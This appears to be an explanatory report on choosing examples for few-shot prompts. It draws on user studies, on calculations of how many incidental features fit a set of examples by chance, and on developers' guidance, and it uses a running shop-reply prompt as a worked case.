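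## How people choose examples and misjudge what they convey

In the experiments above, researchers chose the examples, often with great care, whereas the shop owner used the first three replies she found. Several studies have looked at how ordinary people write prompts and how well they judge the results. Most of these studies are about written instructions, and examples appear only when participants decide to add them. Claims about how people choose examples therefore rest partly on research into how people teach one another.

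### Trusting one success

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a prototype tool for designing a chatbot through prompts. The participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing them systematically. They expected prompting to work like instructing other people, so they preferred to tell the model what to do and tended to avoid giving examples. They also generalised too readily from a single success.

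One success is weak evidence that a prompt works. Suppose an author considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before she tests her prompt. After one good reply, the chance that the prompt works at least 90% of the time is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. After ten good replies and no bad ones, it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. Both figures assume that her test messages are a random sample of the messages the prompt will receive, which would not be true of ten old refund complaints, for example.

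People still tend to test narrowly, and non-experts often edit a prompt with only one scenario in mind (Subramonyam et al., 2025). But better checking may not be enough. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions who wrote and edited prompts for code. The programmers struggled even though the problems were at their level and software checked whether the code was correct.

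Jiang (2022) interviewed industry teams that were building prototypes with prompts and identified the effort of finding examples as one of their challenges.

### Examples that didn't work as expected

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, studied 37 people with no programming experience. The participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted a flood of comments. Each of them marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which recorded their own preferences, and then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each of three tools:

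- In the labelling tool, participants marked more comments, and a simple statistical classifier learned from the marks. The tool kept presenting the comments that the classifier was least sure about.
- In the rule tool, participants listed words and phrases, and the filter removed comments that matched.
- In the prompt tool, participants described the comments they didn't want, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 applied the description.

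The table compares the final filters, in percentage points. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed, and precision is the share of removed comments that the participant had wanted to remove. F1 combines the two.

| Measure | Prompts compared with labelling | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | +20.5 | +23.2 |
| Precision | +7.4 | −2.3 |
| F1 | +14.1 | +10.5 |
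| Accuracy | −0.3 | +0.1 |

Only the differences in recall and F1 were statistically significant. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments, so a 20-point gain in recall means the prompt filters caught about seven more unwanted comments. Since accuracy didn't change, they must also have removed about seven more harmless ones. GPT-4 applied the descriptions broadly, which suits somebody who would rather lose a few good comments than see a bad one.

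The labels went to a much weaker learner than GPT-4, which could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that examples convey less than descriptions.

The prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and participants found them hard to improve after that. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment rather than narrow an existing description, because narrowing took more thought. One participant couldn't get GPT-4 to separate minor insults from serious attacks.

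At this point many participants added examples to their prompts, pasting in comments that the filter had got wrong. Four of them used more than five. Some were surprised that the filter still kept comments they had given as examples of what to remove. One had copied in an unwanted comment, and GPT-4 "still wouldn't remove it".

These participants seem to have expected an example to work like an entry on a blocklist. In the rule tool, a phrase copied from a comment would always match that comment. In a prompt, an example is only one piece of evidence alongside a written description, and the model may weigh the two differently from the author. The study didn't establish why GPT-4 kept those comments.

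Another participant worried about the opposite problem with the labelling tool. If all the unwanted comments happened to mention Texas, the AI might learn from this incidental feature to remove anything about Texas. The same participant thought examples in a prompt helped up to a point, but that GPT-4 got confused when many of them were very similar.

### Overconfidence about what a prompt covers

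Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, measured how well people judge their own prompts. Participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what an email address should look like. They then judged test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the descriptions.

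Participants rated how well they had covered their preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after they saw the test cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the stolen bread. The second drop may be smaller because the subject is narrower, whereas articles can be about anything.

The ratings are a rough measure. The earlier question was about participants' preferences in general and the later one was about the issues these particular cases raised, so some of the fall in ratings may come from the wording. For each subject, about 30 people wrote a description rather than choosing examples. Overconfidence could be worse with examples, because a description at least names the things it covers, but the study didn't test that.

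Some participants were wrong about their own preferences. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". For email addresses, written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information, though this may have been chance. The shop owner could make the same mistake, believing she wants an apology in every reply until she reads one in an answer about opening hours.

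### What people leave out

An incomplete prompt often works anyway, because the model fills the gaps with its usual behaviour. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if more than 98% of the model's outputs met it.

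| Type of unstated requirement | Guessed by the models |
|---|---|
| About format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
| Found in developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Conditional, such as giving a weather warning when one is needed | 22.9% |

The three models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Stronger models guessed more, so current ones would probably do better than these figures.

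The second row suggests that developers spend many words on things a model would do anyway. The comparison with the overall average is a little unfair to them, though, because some of the other requirements were listed after an analysis of models' mistakes showed that models had failed to meet them.

An author may credit her examples for something the model does by default, such as putting a neat summary at the top of each answer. Yang and colleagues found that these defaults are less stable than behaviour the prompt asks for when a company updates the model. About 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to write easily skimmed text without being asked.

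Stating every requirement in a prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Prompt writers therefore have to decide which requirements to state, and based on the developers' prompts, people don't seem to be good at this. But Yang and colleagues didn't observe anyone writing a prompt, and the human judges selected from requirements that GPT-4o had proposed.

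### Letting the model ask

Instead of relying on the author to think of everything, a model can ask her. Li and colleagues compared six ways of finding out what somebody wants:

| Method | Source of the cases or questions | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling random articles | An existing collection | Marks each one |
| Labelling varied articles | The same kind of collection, taking one from each of 15 groups in turn | Marks each one |
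| Writing a description | The person | Writes a paragraph |
| Invented edge cases | GPT-4 | Judges cases such as an unusual email address |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | Answers questions such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" |
| Open questions | GPT-4 | Answers at any length |

They tried the two methods that label existing articles only for articles, since the other two subjects had no ready collection of cases.

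A good method should take little effort and lead to accurate predictions. Li and colleagues write this as a quantity to minimise:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

The variable s is whatever the person supplied, and C(s) measures the effort of supplying it, such as the number of words typed. The function f gives the person's real answers, f̂(s) gives the model's predictions, and A is the average gap between them. The weights α and β set how much effort matters compared with accuracy. In the experiment, everyone had five minutes, so the methods differed mainly in how much they taught GPT-4. GPT-4's score on each test case was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80% and the person answered "no", it scored 0.2.

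Yes-or-no questions from GPT-4 led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three subjects, though the difference for the stolen bread was not statistically significant because there were too few participants. The other kinds of question did better than descriptions in most comparisons. On articles, GPT-4's questions, especially the open ones, also worked significantly better than labelling existing articles. Participants generally found it less tiring to judge cases or answer yes or no than to write a description.

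Wang and colleagues' participants also rated labelling as less demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. People seem to find it easier to judge a case than to think of one, and an author choosing examples has to think of them. The shop owner could quickly answer a question such as "Should a reply about opening hours also begin with an apology?", but she might never have thought to ask it.

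GPT-4 generated these questions because the researchers told it to. Yang and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which models often failed to detect ambiguous requests. Unless the prompt's author asks for questions, the model may never raise the one about Sunday.

### Showing and telling

Sumers and colleagues (2023) compared teaching with examples to teaching with language in experiments where people taught each other concepts. Language worked better for complex concepts. When the researchers removed features such as shape and colour from the teachers' view of the objects, teaching with language became much less effective, but teaching with examples did not. They concluded that language can pass on an abstract rule directly, whereas a learner who sees only examples has to infer it.

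Examples still have advantages. Wu (2021), summarising earlier research on people, reports that examples can make it harder to infer the underlying rule, but that rules take longer to learn. Examples also help when the teacher can't state the rule. In interviews, Wang and colleagues' participants preferred to label comments when they had a sense of what they disliked but couldn't define it. They found prompts easiest when they had a clear, general preference, such as avoiding violence, and keyword rules easiest for a specific topic or event.

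The shop owner's tone is probably easier to show with examples, while the condition "apologise only when we made a mistake" is easier to state in an instruction. This is an inference from how people learn, and a model can respond differently. In Si and colleagues' tests, telling text-davinci-002 that punctuation was the deciding feature seldom got the model to use it, although a person would have understood the instruction at once.

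### Why authors pick uninformative examples

An author already knows what she means, which makes it hard for her to see other readings of her examples. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. One of Wang and colleagues' participants experienced it with a written prompt, finding that the AI "wouldn't know what I was talking about" until the participant changed the wording. The falling ratings in Li and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but they also fit simple forgetfulness, since people can't know whether a description covers a type of article they haven't thought about.

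People may also use whatever examples come to mind, but the evidence from prompts is indirect because none of these studies recorded how people choose examples from memory. Wang and colleagues' participants often worked on a few comments that the filter had just misjudged, adjusting the prompt until GPT-4 got those right. A mistake is a useful example because it shows where the model and the author disagree. But mistakes found in one sitting may share a topic or a phrase, just as three replies from one folder do.

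Typical examples come to mind easily but often give little information about where a rule stops. Suppose the shop refunds items up to a price limit at once and asks for a photo of anything more expensive. The limit could be any multiple of £10 from £10 to £100. If the owner gives two typical examples, a £15 mug refunded at once and a £90 coat that needs a photo, seven limits fit, from £20 to £80. If she uses a £40 kettle refunded at once and a £45 lamp that needs a photo, only a £40 limit fits.

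Conditional requirements are easy to miss for a similar reason. Suppose one message in ten comes from abroad, and those customers need a customs form. Three randomly chosen messages would include at least one from abroad only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and raising that chance to 90% would take 22 messages. An owner who remembers the condition can cover it by deliberately including one message from abroad.

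People are often least sure how to label boundary cases. The person who changed their mind about ".edu" addresses would have given a misleading example if asked for one beforehand. A wrong label on a £45 lamp is also more misleading than one on a £15 mug, because a reader would probably dismiss the mug's label as a mistake.

The best example also depends on what the learner wrongly believes. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) illustrates this with fractions. One student multiplies fractions as if adding them, keeping the common denominator, and gets 2/5 for 1/5 × 2/5. Another adds fractions as if multiplying them, combining the denominators as well as the numerators, and gets 3/10 for 1/5 + 2/5. The first student needs to see that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/25, which the second already knows.

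A teacher usually has to discover the misconception. Ross and Andreas's method, ATOM, does this in two steps, which it repeats after each of the student's guesses:

1. For each type of student, it calculates how probable the guesses so far would be, and it picks the type that makes them most probable.
2. It chooses the next example to give that type of student the greatest belief in the correct rule.

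In simulations with fractions, English past tenses and mathematical functions, ATOM taught better than both GPT-4 and a Bayesian teacher that never revised its guess about the student. Some simulated students held a wrong rule that agreed with the right one on all but a few inputs. If the right rule were "prime numbers" and the student believed "odd numbers", the examples 3, 5, 7 and 11 would fit both rules, while 2 and 9 would each fit only one.

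Ross and Andreas also tested human students, giving them a partly wrong hint about a mystery function and then ten minutes to work out what the function did. The students learned better from both ATOM and GPT-4 than from randomly chosen examples.

These results support choosing examples to correct a particular misconception, but the students were people or simulated Bayesian learners, not language models. A prompt writer could treat a model's usual preference, such as classifying reviews by sentiment, as its misconception and pick examples that contradict it. That might fail with a language model even where it would work with a Bayesian student. It failed when Si and colleagues used counterexamples to steer text-davinci-002 from sentiment to punctuation.

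## Ways to make the intended feature clear

Counterexamples can only rule out interpretations that the prompt's author has thought of. Her examples also share features she has never noticed, and a short calculation shows how many of these will seem to explain the labels.

### How many features fit by coincidence

Suppose the person sorting the shop's messages into "positive" and "negative" puts four labelled messages in a prompt. Each message has 20 incidental yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions a price or contains a question mark, and each feature is present half the time, whatever the label. The chance that one feature matches all n labels is (1/2)ⁿ. The chance that it is the exact reverse of them is the same, and a reversed feature predicts the labels just as well ("no question mark means positive"). With m features, the expected number that track the labels perfectly is

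m × 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

Adding examples makes it less likely that they all share an unintended feature by chance. Suppose there are 20 unintended features, and each independently takes one of two equally likely values in each example. With four examples, an average of 20 × 2/16 = 2.5 of these features have the same value in every example. With eight, the average is 20 × 2/256, or about 0.16. The chance that at least one feature does so falls from 93% to 15%.

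A real message has far more than 20 features. With 1,000, about eight would still fit after eight examples, though most would be too odd for a model to favour. Some features also tend to occur together. If complaints are longer than thank-you notes 90% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that length will match the labels in all eight random examples, and a 19% chance with 16 examples. Adding random examples quickly rules out features that match the labels by accident, but is slow to rule out a feature that really does go with the label.

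### Pairs that differ in one respect

She could instead write two messages that are nearly the same:

- "Thank you for the quick delivery. The kettle works well." (positive)
- "Thank you for the quick delivery. The kettle leaks." (negative)

Both messages are polite, mention a kettle and open with thanks. Because their labels differ, this one pair rules out every feature the messages share as an explanation for the labels, including features the writer never noticed and those that usually go with complaints.

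It is hard to write pairs that differ only in the intended feature. Changing "works well" to "leaks", for example, also shortens the message by a word. Suppose each of the 20 features changes by accident in 10% of pairs. A feature still matches the labels after two pairs only if it changes in both, and in the same direction relative to the labels. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.005.

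| Examples in the prompt | Expected number of the 20 features that still fit |
|---|---|
| Four random messages | 2.5 |
| Eight random messages | 0.16 |
| Two pairs (four messages) | 0.1 |

The example pairs should differ in topic, length and tone, because two pairs about kettles don't show whether the rule also applies to jumpers.

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to its Gemini models, gives an example of varying a feature the model shouldn't copy. Its two examples are meant to teach the model to prefer the shorter of two explanations. The shorter explanation comes first in one example and second in the other, so a rule based on position, such as "choose the second one," fits only one of them.

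The best direct evidence for choosing informative examples comes from *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where pairs that identified the task beat ambiguous pairs, though the researchers drew each kind from a pool of only ten. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts in which a single example decides between two rules that fit all the others. In one task, the rules are adding a fixed number of tokens and multiplying the number of tokens. Turning two tokens into four fits both "add two" and "double", but turning three into six fits only "double". These prompts test methods for tracing an answer back to the words that influenced it, so they don't measure how often one decisive example is enough.

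Si and colleagues' counterexamples worked well for some features but hardly at all for punctuation, so even well-chosen examples can fail if the intended feature is hard for the model to detect.

### A rule beside the examples

Stating the rule was one of the remedies that helped instruction-tuned models in Si and colleagues' tests. More recent work suggests what the stated rule should contain. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, examples that followed one of 48 hidden rules. Each example had several attributes, each of them low, medium or high. A rule might be "yes if A is low and C is medium or high", with every other attribute irrelevant. The models saw 100 or 200 examples of a rule, and the researchers checked that no other rule of the same kind fitted them.

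The models often predicted the answers to new cases well but stated the rule poorly. They tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels, even though the examples ruled these out. Liu, Wan and Liu then added parts of the rule to the prompt. Giving only the relevant attributes, or only one other part of the rule, was generally not enough. Giving the attributes together with their allowed levels helped a great deal, but adding one wrong level could undo much of the gain.

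By analogy, "pay attention to length" names a feature without its value, while "one to three sentences" gives both. An instruction to apologise "for damaged, late or returned orders" would wrongly include returns if the owner sees no reason to apologise for them. The experiment scored the models' statements of the rule, so the effect on ordinary replies may be smaller.

A written rule can also reduce the influence of the examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained two copies of a model that handles images, one on prompts whose demonstrations followed an unstated rule and the other on the same prompts with the rule written out. The first copy gained 17 to 22 points over the untrained version, and the second gained about 12. Shuffling the demonstrations' answers had less effect on the second copy, which suggests that it relied on the rule more than on the demonstrations.

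Written rules can make a model rely less on the examples in a prompt. That is a drawback for anyone training a model to learn from demonstrations, but it is useful to a prompt writer whose rules are complete. If she writes rules about refunds and leaves the examples to convey her tone, the tone may come through more weakly. Giving the reason for a rule, such as that customers read on their phones, helps with cases the rule doesn't mention.

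### Marking the examples and explaining exceptions

Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI all show examples inside labelled tags, which mark where each example begins and ends. This practice fits the evidence that separators affect accuracy, but the tags don't show which features of an example to copy.

A sentence such as "These replies show the tone and length to use, and their topics just happened to come up" can make the intended feature clear. The closest evidence comes from the tests of bad advice on Gemini, where labelling the answers as negative examples or as other people's cases removed nearly all of their effect. Models can therefore respond to a description of what examples are for, but nobody seems to have tested whether a sentence like this one stops a topic from carrying over while leaving the tone in place.

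Boundary cases need more explanation than typical ones because they can look like mistakes. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts with four small calculations in which a symbol stood for an unnamed operation. In some prompts all four fitted the same operation, such as addition, while in others one fitted a different operation, such as multiplication. In the mixed prompts, probes trained to read the rule from the model's internal states found signs of both rules, mostly from layers 5 to 20 onwards, so the model had not discarded the minority rule early.

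An unexplained exception may leave a model following two conflicting rules. Suppose a shop owner's examples include a refund she gave for a dropped mug because the customer was a regular. The message doesn't show that reason, so the example may make the model more likely to refund dropped mugs in general. She should write the reason beside the example or leave the example out.

### Letting the model ask

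A model that asks about a gap in its prompt doesn't have to guess. The experiments with GPT-4's questions showed that people can easily answer questions they wouldn't have thought to raise. But models often don't ask on their own. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude handles such a gap by deciding based on its best guess of what the user wants.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends specifying when the model should ask about an important ambiguity. OpenAI's newer *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, sometimes when a user would prefer it to carry on. One of the guide's suggested prompts tells the model to finish everything it can before asking, so that the user has something concrete to approve.

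That would suit the shop, where the model could draft a reply to an unusual message and attach a question for the owner. She could then add her answer to the prompt to cover later messages of that kind. The model shouldn't ask the customer, who doesn't know the shop's policy.

### Choosing examples automatically

Software can also choose examples from a large collection. Some methods pick the examples most similar to the query, some balance similarity against variety, and others favour examples whose solutions have the most steps or test whole sets of examples together. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng and colleagues compared five such methods with random choice and with taking the most similar examples. Each method gave recent open models eight worked maths problems.

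In most cases, no method did better than a prompt with no examples and only an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Choosing the solutions with the most steps did better on two models with four or six examples, but only by around 0.2%, which is too small to mean much. Examples significantly helped weaker or older models, such as Llama 2 7B.

Those results concern skills that a strong model already has. No method can draw a shop's policy on apologies from a model's general ability, so examples could still matter more for teaching such a policy. But an automatic method for picking examples can only optimise the score it receives. If the labelled cases behind the score are all refund requests, the method will pick examples that work on refund requests, and the Sunday question will stay untested.

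Choosing examples similar to the query also makes the intended feature harder to identify, because these examples share many features and so allow more interpretations than a varied set does. However, the topic they share is usually the query's own, so copying it is harmless.

### When examples lower the score

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They scored each model with F1, averaged over the four topics and shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

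| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The smallest Llama did poorly until it was given one example, which probably helped by showing the required form of answer. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best with no examples. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance, since Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would have needed at least 700 articles to detect gains of that size reliably.

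The drops for the two larger Llamas are big, but the number of examples may not be the only cause. The study used one fixed set of examples for each count and always grouped them by topic. A prompt with one example shows only one of the four labels, and the last examples in a longer prompt may all have the same label. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none on a 14-topic task for a similar reason.

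The scoring is also in doubt. Dwivedi and Soni first used a program that failed to find a topic in up to 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers. After they replaced it, the model's score with five examples rose from 25.6 to 78.5. They attribute the failures to long answers and print a typical one, which ends by classifying the article as "World". But the original program, as printed, looks for a topic name anywhere in the answer, so it would have found "World". The study also cut off every answer at 20 tokens, yet the printed answer takes more than 20 tokens to reach the topic.

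The corrected program takes the first topic name it finds, so an answer that begins "This article about the business side of football" would count as "Business", regardless of what came next. Some of the apparent harm from examples could therefore come from scoring errors.

Cheng and colleagues found a scoring fault that made examples seem to improve reasoning. Common test software took the last number in a model's output as its answer to a school maths problem. Models given no examples often put the answer in a box, as the prompt asked, and the software could misread it. Examples led models to write answers that the software could read. When the researchers corrected the scoring, prompts without examples did best.

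They also replaced half of the words in the worked solutions with "XXX". In most settings this barely lowered accuracy, which suggests the models were following the instruction and largely ignoring the examples. In the tests of false theories, by contrast, the examples had more influence than the words around them. This may be because a strong model can already solve school maths but can learn an invented theory only from the prompt.

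### What developers advise

As of October 2026, Anthropic's guide recommends a few well-crafted examples that are varied, mirror the real use and cover edge cases. In 2024, Anthropic recommended three to five examples and said that "More examples = better performance". A 2025 version of the guide suggested asking Claude to check a set of examples for relevance, diversity or clarity, or to generate more. Anthropic also notes that a prompt's style can carry over to the output, so removing formatting from the prompt can reduce formatting in the output.

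Google's advice on pairing examples with instructions is inconsistent. Google Cloud recommends including clear instructions with every set of examples, while the Gemini guide recommends always including examples and says users can remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Both warn that with too many examples, a model may fit its response too closely to them.

One of Google Cloud's illustrations gives a good reason to keep the instructions when adding an example. The task is to turn a product description into JSON, and the example is added to get lower-case field names. The new output has lower-case names, but it also gains a field for the product's name, which was in the example but not in the earlier output. The prompt's author might want that field or might have software that rejects it.

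In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends keeping examples that encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap. It suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. Leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests. Because the advice covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, that figure doesn't measure the effect of removing examples alone.

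OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a more general guide, recommends diverse inputs, and its sample prompt combines written rules with three tagged reviews. The newer GPT-6 guide has no advice on worked examples, but it warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to material in its context, which could include old examples left unchecked in files.

### A revised prompt for the shop

The owner's original prompt was three refund replies with no instructions. Suppose she wants short replies on every topic and an apology only when the shop is at fault. The written part of her new prompt could be:

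> Reply to the customer's message, whatever it is about. Use one to three short sentences, because customers read our replies on a phone. Apologise only if we made a mistake. Refund orders that arrived damaged or wrong, and unused items returned within 30 days. If a parcel is late, refund the postage. We are open nine to six Monday to Saturday, and ten to four on Sundays. If the answer depends on something that isn't here, draft a reply and add a question for me. The examples show the tone and length to use, but customers may write about other topics.

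Six examples follow, each inside its own tags:

| Customer's message | Reply |
|---|---|
| "My new mug arrived cracked. Can I have a refund?" | "We're sorry your mug arrived cracked. Your refund will reach your card within five days." |
| "I dropped my new mug and it cracked. Can I have a refund?" | "We can't refund a mug that broke after delivery, but a new one is £8." |
| "I ordered the wrong size of jumper. Can I send it back?" | "Yes, that's fine. Send it back within 30 days and we will refund the full price." |
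| "You sent the wrong size of jumper. Can I send it back?" | "Sorry about the mix-up over the size. Send the jumper back and we will refund the full price." |
| "Do you gift-wrap?" | "Yes, for £3 an order." |
| "The lamp came without its instructions." | "Sorry we left them out. They are on the lamp's page on our website. If you would like a printed copy, we will post one." |

The reasons for the changes are:

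- **The mug and jumper pairs** differ mainly in who made the mistake, so they show what an apology depends on. The customer gets a refund in both jumper replies, which rules out "apologise whenever you give a refund".
- **The lamp reply** apologises without a refund, and the gift-wrapping reply has neither, so the topic is no longer always money.
- **The late-parcel reply is gone.** It had the same form as the other refund replies, and its one useful fact, the refunded postage, is easier to state as a rule.
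- **The length rule** names the feature, its limits and its purpose. The replies have one, two or three sentences, so nothing suggests that every reply needs exactly two.
- **The opening hours** are there because no example of tone could supply them. Without them, the model might invent an answer to the Sunday question.
- **The request for a draft and a question** covers messages that she didn't foresee.
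- **The order is mixed.** Strict alternation between apology and no apology would have been another pattern to copy.

She should also look for coincidences she introduced herself. If the reply about ordering the wrong size had only one sentence, every reply with an apology would have two or more sentences and every other reply would have one, so a reply's length would perfectly predict whether it contained an apology.

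Nobody has tested this prompt, so she should compare it with the old one on messages that appear in neither prompt, such as a thank-you note, a message about a late parcel and the Sunday question. If the model answers the Sunday question with "Yes, from ten to four" and no apology, she can try removing one example at a time to see which ones she needs.
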